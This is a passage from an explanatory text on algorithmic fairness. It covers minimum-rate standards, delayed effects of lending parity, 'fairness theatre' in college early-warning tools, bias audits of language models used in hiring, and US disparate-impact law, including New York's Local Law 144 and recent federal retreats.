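Mittelstadt and colleagues propose setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. In the example above, a hospital could require the model to detect at least 80% of cancers in each group. The developer would flag the 25 people in group B at 40% risk without changing the predictions for group A. This would find 10 more cancers and add 15 false alarms, a net increase of only five errors. The resulting model would show a gap of 10 percentage points on an equal-opportunity test, while the levelled-down model would show none, even though it detects fewer cancers in both groups.

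On the income data, setting a minimum selection rate raised the rate for women to match men's without lowering the rate for men. The resulting model was less accurate overall than one that met statistical parity in the usual way. A lower minimum preserved more accuracy but left part of the gap. The plots of these trade-offs use the training data because results on new data were noisier, so the minimum may hold less exactly for new people. Someone also has to decide how high the minimum should be and pay for what it requires, such as extra scans.

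### Delayed effects

A minimum selection rate helps people only if being selected is good for them. Getting a loan can hurt a borrower, because defaulting damages their credit record. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) shows when lending more to a disadvantaged group raises its average credit score and when doing so lowers it.

In their main simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after default. Someone who repays with probability ρ can therefore expect a change of

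75ρ − 150(1 − ρ)

which is positive only if ρ is above two thirds. The bank is more cautious. It loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it makes a profit only if ρ is above 80%. People whose chance of repayment is between these two figures would gain from a loan on average, but the bank does not want to lend to them.

Suppose group B has 1,000 members, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 70% chance and 600 have a 40% chance. If they receive loans, their scores are expected to change by +52.5, +7.5 and −60 points, respectively. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

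| Share of group B that gets a loan | Who gets one | Average change across the group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Everyone at 90% | +10.5 points |
| 40% | Everyone at 90% or 70% | +12 points |
| 60% | The same people and 200 of those at 40% | 0 |
| 70% | The same people and 300 of those at 40% | −6 points |

Without a parity requirement, the bank lends to 20% of group B. If it lends to 40% of group A, statistical parity can help group B by leading the bank to lend to more people who would benefit. At rates above 42.5%, group B does worse than it would have without the requirement, though its average score still rises. Above 60%, its average score falls. In general, parity harms a group in absolute terms when it raises the group's selection rate so far that the losses from extra defaults outweigh the gains from repaid loans.

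Liu and colleagues show that parity is most likely to lower the disadvantaged group's score when that group is small. To equalise the rates, the bank can either refuse profitable customers in the larger group A or make bad loans in the smaller group B. The smaller group B is, the less the bad loans cost compared with refusing those customers, so the common rate ends up close to the one the bank would have chosen for group A. Group B's score then falls if that rate is past its harm threshold.

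Equal opportunity can cause the same harm. It can also reduce lending to the disadvantaged group if the bank was already lending to a larger share of that group's good borrowers than of the other group's. Liu and colleagues found that statistical parity can help a group in cases where equal opportunity harms it, and vice versa. By contrast, a bank that only maximises profit never lowers a group's average score in their model, because they assume that any loan worth making for the bank also benefits the borrower on average.

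"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" (Liu et al., 2018) tested the effects of parity requirements on lending, using 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, statistical parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity had about the same effect as lending without a parity requirement. When a default cost ten times as much as a repaid loan earned, neither requirement increased lending enough to lower the average score, because the bank had been so cautious that it turned away many people who would have benefited from a loan.

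The data on scores and repayment were real, but the loans and their consequences were simulated, and the gains and losses of 75 and 150 points were assumed. The model covers a single round of lending and treats a refusal as harmless, leaving out what a rejected applicant loses by not buying a home or starting a business. Liu and colleagues also show that if a bank underestimates how well a disadvantaged group repays, parity helps the group in more cases. They cite a model of the labour market by Lily Hu and Yiling Chen in which statistical parity in temporary jobs leads to lasting equality in permanent ones.

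Liu and colleagues suggest that if the bank can predict how loans will affect people's scores, it should base its lending directly on those predictions. The bank would raise the disadvantaged group's average score as far as possible while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. In the example, it would lend to 40% of group B if it could afford to, whatever the rate in group A.

Later researchers built long-term effects into training. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, introduced an algorithm that lets the user set a limit on the probability of getting a model with unfair long-term effects. Given enough data and some mild assumptions, it will also find a fair model if one exists. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* describes a common approach, in which researchers record what happened to people after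 earlier decisions and reweight those records to estimate what a new rule would have done. A lender can use this approach only if it has followed its borrowers long enough to have such records, and the method protects borrowers only on the outcome the lender chose to measure.

### Fairness theatre

Organisations that buy their software often cannot retrain it and can only adjust its output. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied the effects of such adjustments on early-warning systems, which colleges use to predict who will not finish their programmes and offer those students help. They used records of 168,550 new students at a public college in Ontario. Because they could not experiment on the vendor's system, they built a replica with the same type of model and applied six published correction methods to its predictions. They tested the results on 42,138 students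 they had kept out of training.

A "positive" in this study is a student who the model predicts will succeed. A false positive is therefore a student who drops out, fails or transfers without appearing on an advisor's list. A false negative is a successful student who takes up an advisor's time.

One method, called Modification with Bias Scores, aimed to equalise the true positive rates of women and men.

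| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 96.6% | 99.8% | 93.1% | 99.5% |
| False positive rate | 56.1% | 83.7% | 40.6% | 73.4% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap in false positive rates from 15.5 to 10.3. A college that looked only at these gaps would see progress on both parts of equalised odds. But the system now missed 84% of the women and 73% of the men who would not finish. McConvey and colleagues call this fairness theatre, meaning that the metrics improve while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

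A second method adjusted each group's cut-off so that the model predicted success for about half of the group. This brought selection rates close together and identified many more struggling students. Among struggling domestic students, the share overlooked fell from 44% to 16%. But the method also flagged about half of all students, while the college's advisors could realistically contact only 8% to 25%. At a college with 15 advisors and 3,000 new students, each advisor would have to contact about 100 students in the first weeks of term.

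Two other methods widened the gap they were meant to close. The researchers' implementation of both treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, but the model already predicted success for 92% of them, compared with 76% of domestic students. One of the methods changed 706 predictions, all for international students, and raised their predicted success rate to 96%. The share of struggling international students whom the model failed to identify rose from 56% to 77%.

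McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to treat the group with the lower predicted success rate as disadvantaged. One method now cut the gap from 16 percentage points to 9, though it overlooked more struggling domestic students than before, and the other changed nothing. Neither rule is enough to determine who is disadvantaged, because that depends on how being flagged affects students. Domestic students are disadvantaged if a flag mainly brings stigma, since the model flags them more often, but struggling international students are disadvantaged if it brings useful help, since the model overlooks more of them.

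The remaining two methods barely changed the predictions. None of the six clearly helped the students whose gender the college had recorded as unknown, a category that included non-binary students and people who had not answered. The original model's true positive rate for these students was 67%, far below its rates for women and men, but the test data included only 42 of them, so the figure is very uncertain.

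The study used a replica of one college's system to show what can go wrong there. The researchers had to adapt some of the methods, so a failure may come from the adaptation rather than the original design. They had no data on whether contact with an advisor would have helped the students the model missed, and they cite limited evidence that advising programmes reduce dropout at all.

### Choosing a test that the model passes

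A developer can also leave the model unchanged and look for a test that it passes. Amsterdam's original Smart Check model looked biased against non-Dutch applicants on three metrics and in their favour on a fourth, the false discovery rate. If the city had wanted to appear fair to migrants, it could have published only that fourth metric, or reported results by gender but not by nationality.

A developer can also make a system appear to reach parity by choosing the test data. Suppose a model selects 40% of group A and 30% of group B, so its true impact ratio is 0.75. In a random sample of 500 people from each group, the measured ratio will be at least 0.8 about 23% of the time. A developer who draws five samples has a 73% chance of finding at least one that passes the four-fifths rule, and one who draws ten has a 93% chance. If the developer reports only the best result, an outsider will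 see nothing wrong with it.

Testing a model on its own training data can hide a gap in error rates between groups. A large model can memorise the correct answer for everyone in that data, so its error rates are zero in every group and equalised odds holds. The same model may make many more mistakes for one group on new people. Mittelstadt and colleagues report that none of the computer vision methods in Zietlow's review used separate data to measure error rates. Their developers may have been careless, but a company could do the same thing to mislead an auditor.

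An auditor can make this harder by committing to the metric, the groups and the test sample before anyone sees the results, and by keeping the sample from the developer. Publishing each group's full confusion matrix also lets others compute metrics the developer left out. Lighthouse Reports did this calculation with Amsterdam's figures and found the widening gap for parents.

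## What parity tests of language models miss

When an employer screens applicants with a general-purpose language model, the model reads a job description and a résumé and returns a rating, or a yes or no. The employer usually has no record of how well similar applicants did in the job, so an auditor cannot compute error rates or calibration. Auditors instead compare selection rates, or test whether the model's answer changes with an applicant's apparent race or sex.

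### How a name-swap audit works

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) used both methods on applications for teaching posts in a large Texas school district. For each of 801 applicants, they gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of interview answers, and asked it for a recommendation from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

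Computing an impact ratio required deciding which scores counted as a pass. When only a 5 counted, women passed more often than men, and Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white applicants, though the sample was too small to measure these gaps precisely. With a pass mark of 4, white applicants had the advantage, and men and women passed at nearly equal rates. With a pass mark of 3, pass rates were nearly equal by both race and sex. An invented example shows how a single set of ratings can produce such a reversal.

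| Pass mark | Group A passes | Group B passes | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 26% | 0.77 (A is behind) |
| 4 | 70% | 55% | 0.79 (B is behind) |
| 3 | 95% | 95% | 1.00 |

If everyone else scored 2, the averages are 3.85 and 3.76, which look almost equal. An employer who set the pass mark after seeing this table could choose which ratio to report.

Real applicants also differ in experience, so none of these ratios can show whether the model reacts to race. Gaebler and colleagues therefore ran a correspondence experiment, a method that social scientists have long used to detect discrimination by employers and landlords. It has four steps:

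1. Take a real application and remove the name, title, pronouns, college and other signs of race or sex.
2. Make eight copies, one for each combination of four races and two sexes, and give each a name typical of that group.
3. Ask the model to identify the applicant's race and sex, to check that the names work as signals.
4. Have the model rate every copy, and compare the average ratings.

The copies of each application have the same qualifications, so base rates cannot explain a gap in their ratings. Only names and similar signals change, so the objection to counterfactual fairness does not apply either. Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and found moderately higher ratings for women than for men, and generally for Black, Hispanic and Asian names than for white ones.

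Passing this test proves little, because a system that deleted every name before rating the applicants would pass. Yet when Gaebler and colleagues removed names and pronouns from the real applications, the impact ratios barely changed, and a simple statistical model could still predict race and sex quite accurately from the remaining text.

### Averages that cancel out

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) adapted the design of Kline's experiment with invented applications. The researchers asked 14 models whether to invite applicants to a phone interview, using 24,024 pairs of profiles that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI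 released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex.

A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the 3.0-point gap, gave the two names different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. These figures imply that only the Black name got an interview in about 2,180 pairs, and only the white name did in about 1,460. If those two counts had been equal, the gap would have been zero and the model would have shown perfect parity, even though the name still decided the outcome in thousands of pairs. Some of these reversals may be unrelated to race, since swapping one white name for another might also change the answer.

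Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, found the same kind of instability in four recent open models. They compared surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which the constitution protects, with other Indian surnames. On average, the surname made no significant difference. But for one surgeon's post, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave "Rahul Damor" 30 points out of 100 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70 for the same qualifications. For a legal post, another model instead favored the applicant whose surname suggested a protected group, by 78 points to 55.

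Roy and colleagues found these examples by searching the results afterwards, and a model can give the same file different scores. The examples are therefore better evidence of arbitrariness than of caste prejudice. When Roy and colleagues presented two résumés together, all four models picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first. A parity test will not detect this order effect if every group is equally likely to come first.

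### Results that depend on the setting

A model may show parity on one output and a gap on another. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying names, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models then estimated a salary, suggested ten jobs and wrote a short recommendation for each version.

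Every model gave men higher average salary estimates, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The jobs suggested for men were only slightly more managerial. Recommendations for women used more words about warmth and fewer about agency, but the recommendations largely echoed the descriptions that the researchers had added. In a smaller test with the same descriptions for both sexes, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models told to act as ordinary recruiters, but in only one of four told to act as senior experts.

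By contrast, most of the post-2023 models that Gao and colleagues tested for sex differences favoured women for interviews. An employer could therefore pass an audit of interview decisions while using a model that suggests lower pay for women. Keita and colleagues mostly used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, so the salary gap they found may not hold for newer ones.

Parity test results can also depend on the rest of the prompt. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that telling models not to discriminate brought gaps close to zero in simple tests. When they kept those instructions but added a company's name, location and description of its culture, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed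 gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same direction.

Asking these commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or sex, and the model's written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

Changing the models' internal activity worked better. The researchers measured how this activity differed between Black and white applicants and between men and women, then shifted it to the midpoint for everyone. This kept the gaps in four open models below 2.5 points. Employers who use a commercial model through an online service usually cannot make this change. The tests were still simpler than real screening because they left out detailed job descriptions.

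*Bias in Language Models* (2024) compares "trick tests", its term for contrived tests that don't reflect realistic use, with tests based on actual tasks. Even among the realistic tasks, a model's bias in one was largely uncorrelated with its bias in another. An auditor therefore has to test the particular use an employer plans.

### Prejudice triggered by dialect

A name-swap audit keeps the applicant's words the same in every copy. If a model penalises the way some people write, the penalty affects all the copies equally, so the comparison doesn't detect it.

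In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested for such a penalty by changing the dialect of a text without mentioning race. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English and translated them into standard American English, so that "they be feelin too real", for example, became "they feel too real". They inserted each text into prompts such as "A person who says … tends to be" and measured how likely the model was to continue with various adjectives. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects and got similar results.

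Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 associated African American English most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When they asked about African Americans explicitly, the top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

Dialect also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The 12 models tested, which ranged from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tended to match speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials with the defendant's text as the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of those who used standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. No court decides cases this way, so these figures do not predict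 real verdicts, but they show that dialect alone can change a model's decision.

Training that makes a model sound less prejudiced may not reduce this problem. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback about its answers. The later model described African Americans much more favourably when asked about them explicitly, but its associations with the dialect had not significantly improved. A developer who tested only the explicit descriptions would have seen progress and missed the associations that remained.

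Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found dialect prejudice in three later models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the models to rate Standard English and dialect versions of the same tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models rated the Standard English versions better on nearly every trait. The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. A recruiter who asks a model to rank candidates may therefore get more biased results than an audit of separate ratings suggests.

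In side-by-side comparisons, naming the dialects widened the gap for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues also trained Llama to give both versions the same score, which narrowed the gap on some traits but widened it on others. Some of the largest gaps were in ratings of how articulate or incoherent a tweet was, which partly reflect a view of the writing rather than the writer. All three models date from 2024, so the study does not show whether the newest models have the same prejudice.

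### Associations in models that pass explicit tests

In *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 looked fair on a standard test. When questions lacked enough information to answer, it said so 98% of the time instead of relying on a stereotype. The researchers then adapted the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from how quickly they sort words into categories. A language model has no comparable reaction time, so they gave it a list of words and asked it to write one of two names or group labels after each.

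For a test about school subjects, the score is

(share of words labelled "girl" that are humanities) + (share of words labelled "boy" that are sciences) − 1

A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every answer fits the stereotype. In one response, GPT-4 labelled seven subjects "girl", five of them humanities, and seven "boy", five of them sciences. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In a test about race, GPT-4 labelled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant ones "black", for a score of 1. Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes tested.

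Bai and colleagues also tested decisions by having GPT-4 write short profiles of a Black and a white candidate, then recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It more often recommended the Black candidate for the secretarial post. An audit that counted only who got a job would find a selection rate of 100% for both groups. The bias was weaker when the researchers asked about one person at a time, which is how many parity tests work.

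Stronger associations correlated with more discriminatory decisions in GPT-4. But Bai and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about how well such associations predict behaviour in both people and models. They also do not consider a score of zero necessarily desirable, since a model with no such associations might be unable to recognise a stereotype.

Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated 15 of the association tests on later models, with and without step-by-step reasoning.

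| Average association score | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Reasoning greatly reduced the score for Claude, but not for Gemini or Llama. The OpenAI figures compare two different models, so reasoning may not explain the whole OpenAI drop. The reduction was largest for well-known stereotypes, such as the one linking Black people with guilt. Reasoning did not similarly reduce associations unrelated to social groups, such as the negative ones of the word "cause". The models may therefore have recognised a sensitive subject and answered more carefully. Apsel and Jones did not test decisions. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests, reasoning removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt became more demanding.

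### When equal answers are wrong

Swap tests count any change in the answer as a fault, but sometimes the correct answer depends on the group. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan et al., 2025) gives the example of the US military draft, which applies to men but not to women. If 100 men and 100 women ask a model whether the draft applies to their sex, and the model says yes to everyone, the impact ratio is 1.0 and half the answers are wrong. A model that answered everyone correctly would have a ratio of 0.

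Some differences between groups concern harm instead of law. Wang and colleagues suggest that calling a Muslim person a terrorist may be more harmful than calling a girl a terrorist, because of the stereotype that links Muslims to terrorism. A content filter that treats the two insults alike would pass a swap test but could underestimate the harm to Muslims.

Wang and colleagues wrote 16,000 questions covering eight scenarios and tested ten models on them. They found that methods for reducing bias can weaken "difference awareness", their term for the ability to recognise relevant differences between groups. They separate questions of fact from questions of value because an auditor can look up a fact, such as who is subject to the draft, but people may reasonably disagree about a value judgement, such as which insult is worse.

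*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) proposes that models often have the relevant knowledge about group differences but fall back on the simpler rule of treating everyone the same. Asking a model first to identify any relevant group differences and then to decide significantly improved results across ten models on four sets of questions, though the weakness still appears when users ask for a decision in one step.

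### Auditing one decision at a time

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, proposes to find the individual decisions that averages hide. The auditor resets an applicant's race, sex, age and close stand-ins for them to the values of the advantaged group, leaves the qualifications unchanged, and runs the scoring model again. If *s* is the score, *x* the applicant's data and *x*′ the reset data, the effect on that applicant is

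Δ = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x*′)

A negative Δ means the protected traits lowered the applicant's score. The method flags the decision if the two scores fall on opposite sides of the cut-off. In one case, resetting the traits raised a rejected applicant's score from 28 to 66, enough to advance.

Barach tested the method on models trained on US census data, with a high income treated as a successful application, and on COMPAS data. In the census test, 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that the reset would have reversed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest effects found 55% of these rejections, while reviewing the same number by group membership found 6%. This would help an auditor with little time. But Barach counts a decision as biased if the reset reverses it, so the test measures how efficiently the method finds such reversals and doesn't independently check whether the decisions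 were unjust.

Correcting every flagged decision raised the impact ratio for women only from 0.08 to 0.45. Education and working hours, which Barach treats as legitimate qualifications, also differed between the sexes, so a gap remained. The explanations that accompany the flags can also be incomplete. For the applicant whose score rose by 38 points, the listed effects of sex, age and race add up to only 21.5, because they come from a simplified copy of the scoring model.

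Barach's models had a separate column for each trait, which makes a trait easy to reset. A résumé has no column for dialect, so an auditor of a language model would have to rewrite the text and might miss other clues to the applicant's group. The model's answers can also vary at random. If it approves a borderline applicant in half of identical requests, any two requests will give different answers half the time, even with the same name on both, so the auditor has to run each version many times before attributing a difference to the name. The method also will not flag the rejection of a qualified applicant if the model rejects that applicant under every name.

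## How disparate-impact law uses group statistics

US courts compared selection rates between groups long before employers used AI. When a practice causes a gap, courts require the employer to justify the practice and then judge that justification, rather than treating the gap itself as proof of a wrong.

### The three-step test

Disparate-impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for its better jobs. The Supreme Court noted that 34% of white men and 12% of Black men in the state had finished high school. It also noted that 58% of white candidates and 6% of Black candidates had passed a similar set of tests. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement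 was significantly related to performance in the jobs.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, the employment title of the Civil Rights Act, in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that would narrow the doctrine sharply, sets out the three steps of a case:

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact on a protected group.
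2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact.

Group-fairness metrics matter mainly at the first step. The flawless hiring model from the first section has an impact ratio of 0.40, so it would probably fail that step. It would then probably pass the second, provided the company's records of who was qualified are sound. At the second step, a court can also ask whether a model predicts the right thing, which selection rates cannot show.

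The third step may matter more for software than it did for diplomas, because developers can often build several models of similar accuracy. If one has an impact ratio of 0.70 and another 0.85, an employer that uses the first may have to explain why. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) says that a bank concerned with fair lending has to use a less discriminatory model if it finds one while preparing its defence. But a rejected applicant rarely has the data to build an alternative model.

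A low impact ratio does not by itself prove illegal disparate impact. In 2003 New Haven, Connecticut, tested firefighters for promotion. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed, so the impact ratios were 0.54 for Black candidates and 0.34 for Hispanic candidates. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact lawsuit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court accepted that the gap was large enough to begin such a case, but held that the city needed strong evidence that it would lose the case before it could discard the results. Without that evidence, discarding them because of the candidates' race was itself discrimination.

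In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written exam for supervisors' posts, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of all the Black candidates and 13.5% of the white ones, a ratio of 1.70. The Supreme Court ruled that this final result was no defence, because Title VII protects individuals and the Black candidates who had failed the exam gained nothing from other people's promotions. An audit that compared only final promotion rates would have missed the disparity in exam pass rates that they complained about.

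Plaintiffs also have to choose whom to compare. *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989) concerned an Alaskan salmon cannery where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other staff were white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough to show disparate impact, and that the plaintiffs had to identify the specific practice that caused it. A hiring model may combine its features in ways that nobody can separate, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 lets a plaintiff challenge an inseparable process as a single practice.

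Watkins and colleagues give the example of women in Brooklyn's fire service, whose numbers could be compared with the population of Brooklyn or of the whole city. Suppose women are half of a city's adults, 15% of the applicants and 14% of the recruits. They look badly underrepresented compared with the population, but not compared with the applicants. Applicants are often the better comparison, unless the employer's rules discourage people from applying. In *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), the US Supreme Court accepted national figures showing that Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards would exclude about 41% of women and under 1% of men. Women below the minimums had little reason to apply, so the applicants' records would have understated the effect.

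### What the four-fifths rule misses

The four-fifths rule gives regulators a quick answer at the first step, but a ratio alone contains no information about how many people it describes. The *z*-value of a gap does, because it divides the gap by the amount of variation one would expect from chance. With *p* as the selection rate of both groups together and *n*₁ and *n*₂ as their sizes,

*z* = (rate₁ − rate₂) / √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

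Courts usually regard a gap as unlikely to be chance when *z* is above about 2.

| | Lower group selected | Higher group selected | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 3 of 10 (30%) | 5 of 10 (50%) | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| Large employer | 5,000 of 10,000 (50%) | 6,000 of 10,000 (60%) | 0.83 | 14.2 |
| Test that most people pass | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 0.81 | 13.9 |

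The small employer fails the four-fifths rule, although one more selection from the lower group would raise the ratio to 0.8. The large employer passes, although a gap as large as its own would almost never arise by chance. If it had selected the lower group at the higher group's rate, it would have selected 1,000 more people from that group. In the third case, members of the lower group are 20 times as likely to fail the test, but the ratio is above 0.8 because it compares pass rates rather than failure rates.

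Significance tests have the opposite weakness, because in large samples they flag even small gaps. Suppose a vendor screens a million people from each group and selects 50.5% of one and 50% of the other. The gap is very unlikely to be due to chance (*z* is about 7), but it is small, with an impact ratio of 0.99. Auditors therefore need both measures, as in the pymetrics study.

Even two respectable statistical tests can give conflicting results. Suppose an employer selects 12 of 20 men and 5 of 20 women. The probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is 2.5% under a chi-squared test and 5.4% under Fisher's exact test, so only the first result is below the usual 5% limit. Watkins and colleagues note that courts resolve such conflicts based on the facts of each case.

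The 1978 guidelines already addressed some of these problems. They allowed regulators to find adverse impact at ratios above 0.8 if the gap was statistically and practically significant, or if the employer had discouraged a group from applying. They also allowed regulators to disregard ratios below 0.8 that came from small numbers.

### How a rule of thumb became a metric

Computer scientists turned the rule into a formula, called it "disparate impact" and built it into fairness software without these exceptions. Watkins and colleagues object that the name now refers to three things: a body of law, a court's finding that someone broke it, and a ratio of two percentages. A developer who calculates the ratio may believe that the software has tested for a legal violation. According to Watkins and colleagues, a ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a court to find a violation,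 and judges give more weight to significance tests.

Watkins and colleagues also argue that the formula misstates the rule. The guidelines compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate, whereas the formula compares a minority's rate with the majority's. Suppose a company selects 50% of white, 50% of Black and 70% of Asian applicants. Under the guidelines, white and Black applicants both have a ratio of 50 / 70 = 0.71. Under the formula, the ratios are 1.0 for Black applicants and 1.4 for Asian applicants, so the disparity doesn't show. Combining all minorities into one group can hide further disparities.

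The formula is also no longer tied to employment, where selection normally benefits the person selected. Software can apply it to arrests or fraud investigations, where a low selection rate is an advantage for a minority.

A significance test estimates whether a gap could be due to chance, but someone still has to judge whether the gap is large enough to matter. An impact ratio helps with that judgment, so Watkins and colleagues go too far when they call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding. They are right, however, that the calculation cannot replace the choice of comparison group, the employer's defence or the search for alternatives.

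### New York City's audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the impact ratios of certain automated hiring tools. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and they have published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

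The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. The law also does not require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts job performance, and the ratios do not cover age or disability.

For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss disparities in whom the employer selects. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply, and 500 from each group score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But the 200 highest scorers could all belong to group A, and if the employer interviews only them, nobody from group B gets an interview.

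Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely determine a decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

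Published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general. An employer with a low ratio has a reason not to publish it, because a rejected applicant could use the figure in a lawsuit. The city has done little to counter this incentive. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

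### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14281 to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The EEOC, which enforces Title VII, decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Kalpana Kotagal, the only Democratic commissioner, objected to the EEOC's enforcement plan and pointed to the growing use of AI hiring tools that can be biased.

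The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Office of Legal Counsel in February 2026 whether the agency's interpretation of the law was constitutional. The Office answered on 9 June that it was not. In its view, Title VII can penalise a disparate impact only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination. It reads each step of the test accordingly:

- The plaintiff must prove that the specific practice, and not some outside factor, caused the gap.
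- The employer need only show that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would work equally well, with no extra cost or burden. If that is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The second change would matter most for AI. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer whose selection procedure had an adverse impact normally had to validate it, for example by collecting data showing that scores predicted important elements of work behaviour. Such a study can expose a model that predicts the wrong thing, though the Office complains that the guidelines list 34 "essential" items of documentation for it, which few employers could understand. If a plausible connection with the job is enough, an employer could defend a hiring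 model without checking its predictions against anyone's performance at work.

Other agencies followed. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) reports that the federal personnel office removed the guidelines from its own rules in July, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures. In August the Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the commission argued such cases exceeded its authority and effectively required companies to make decisions based on race.

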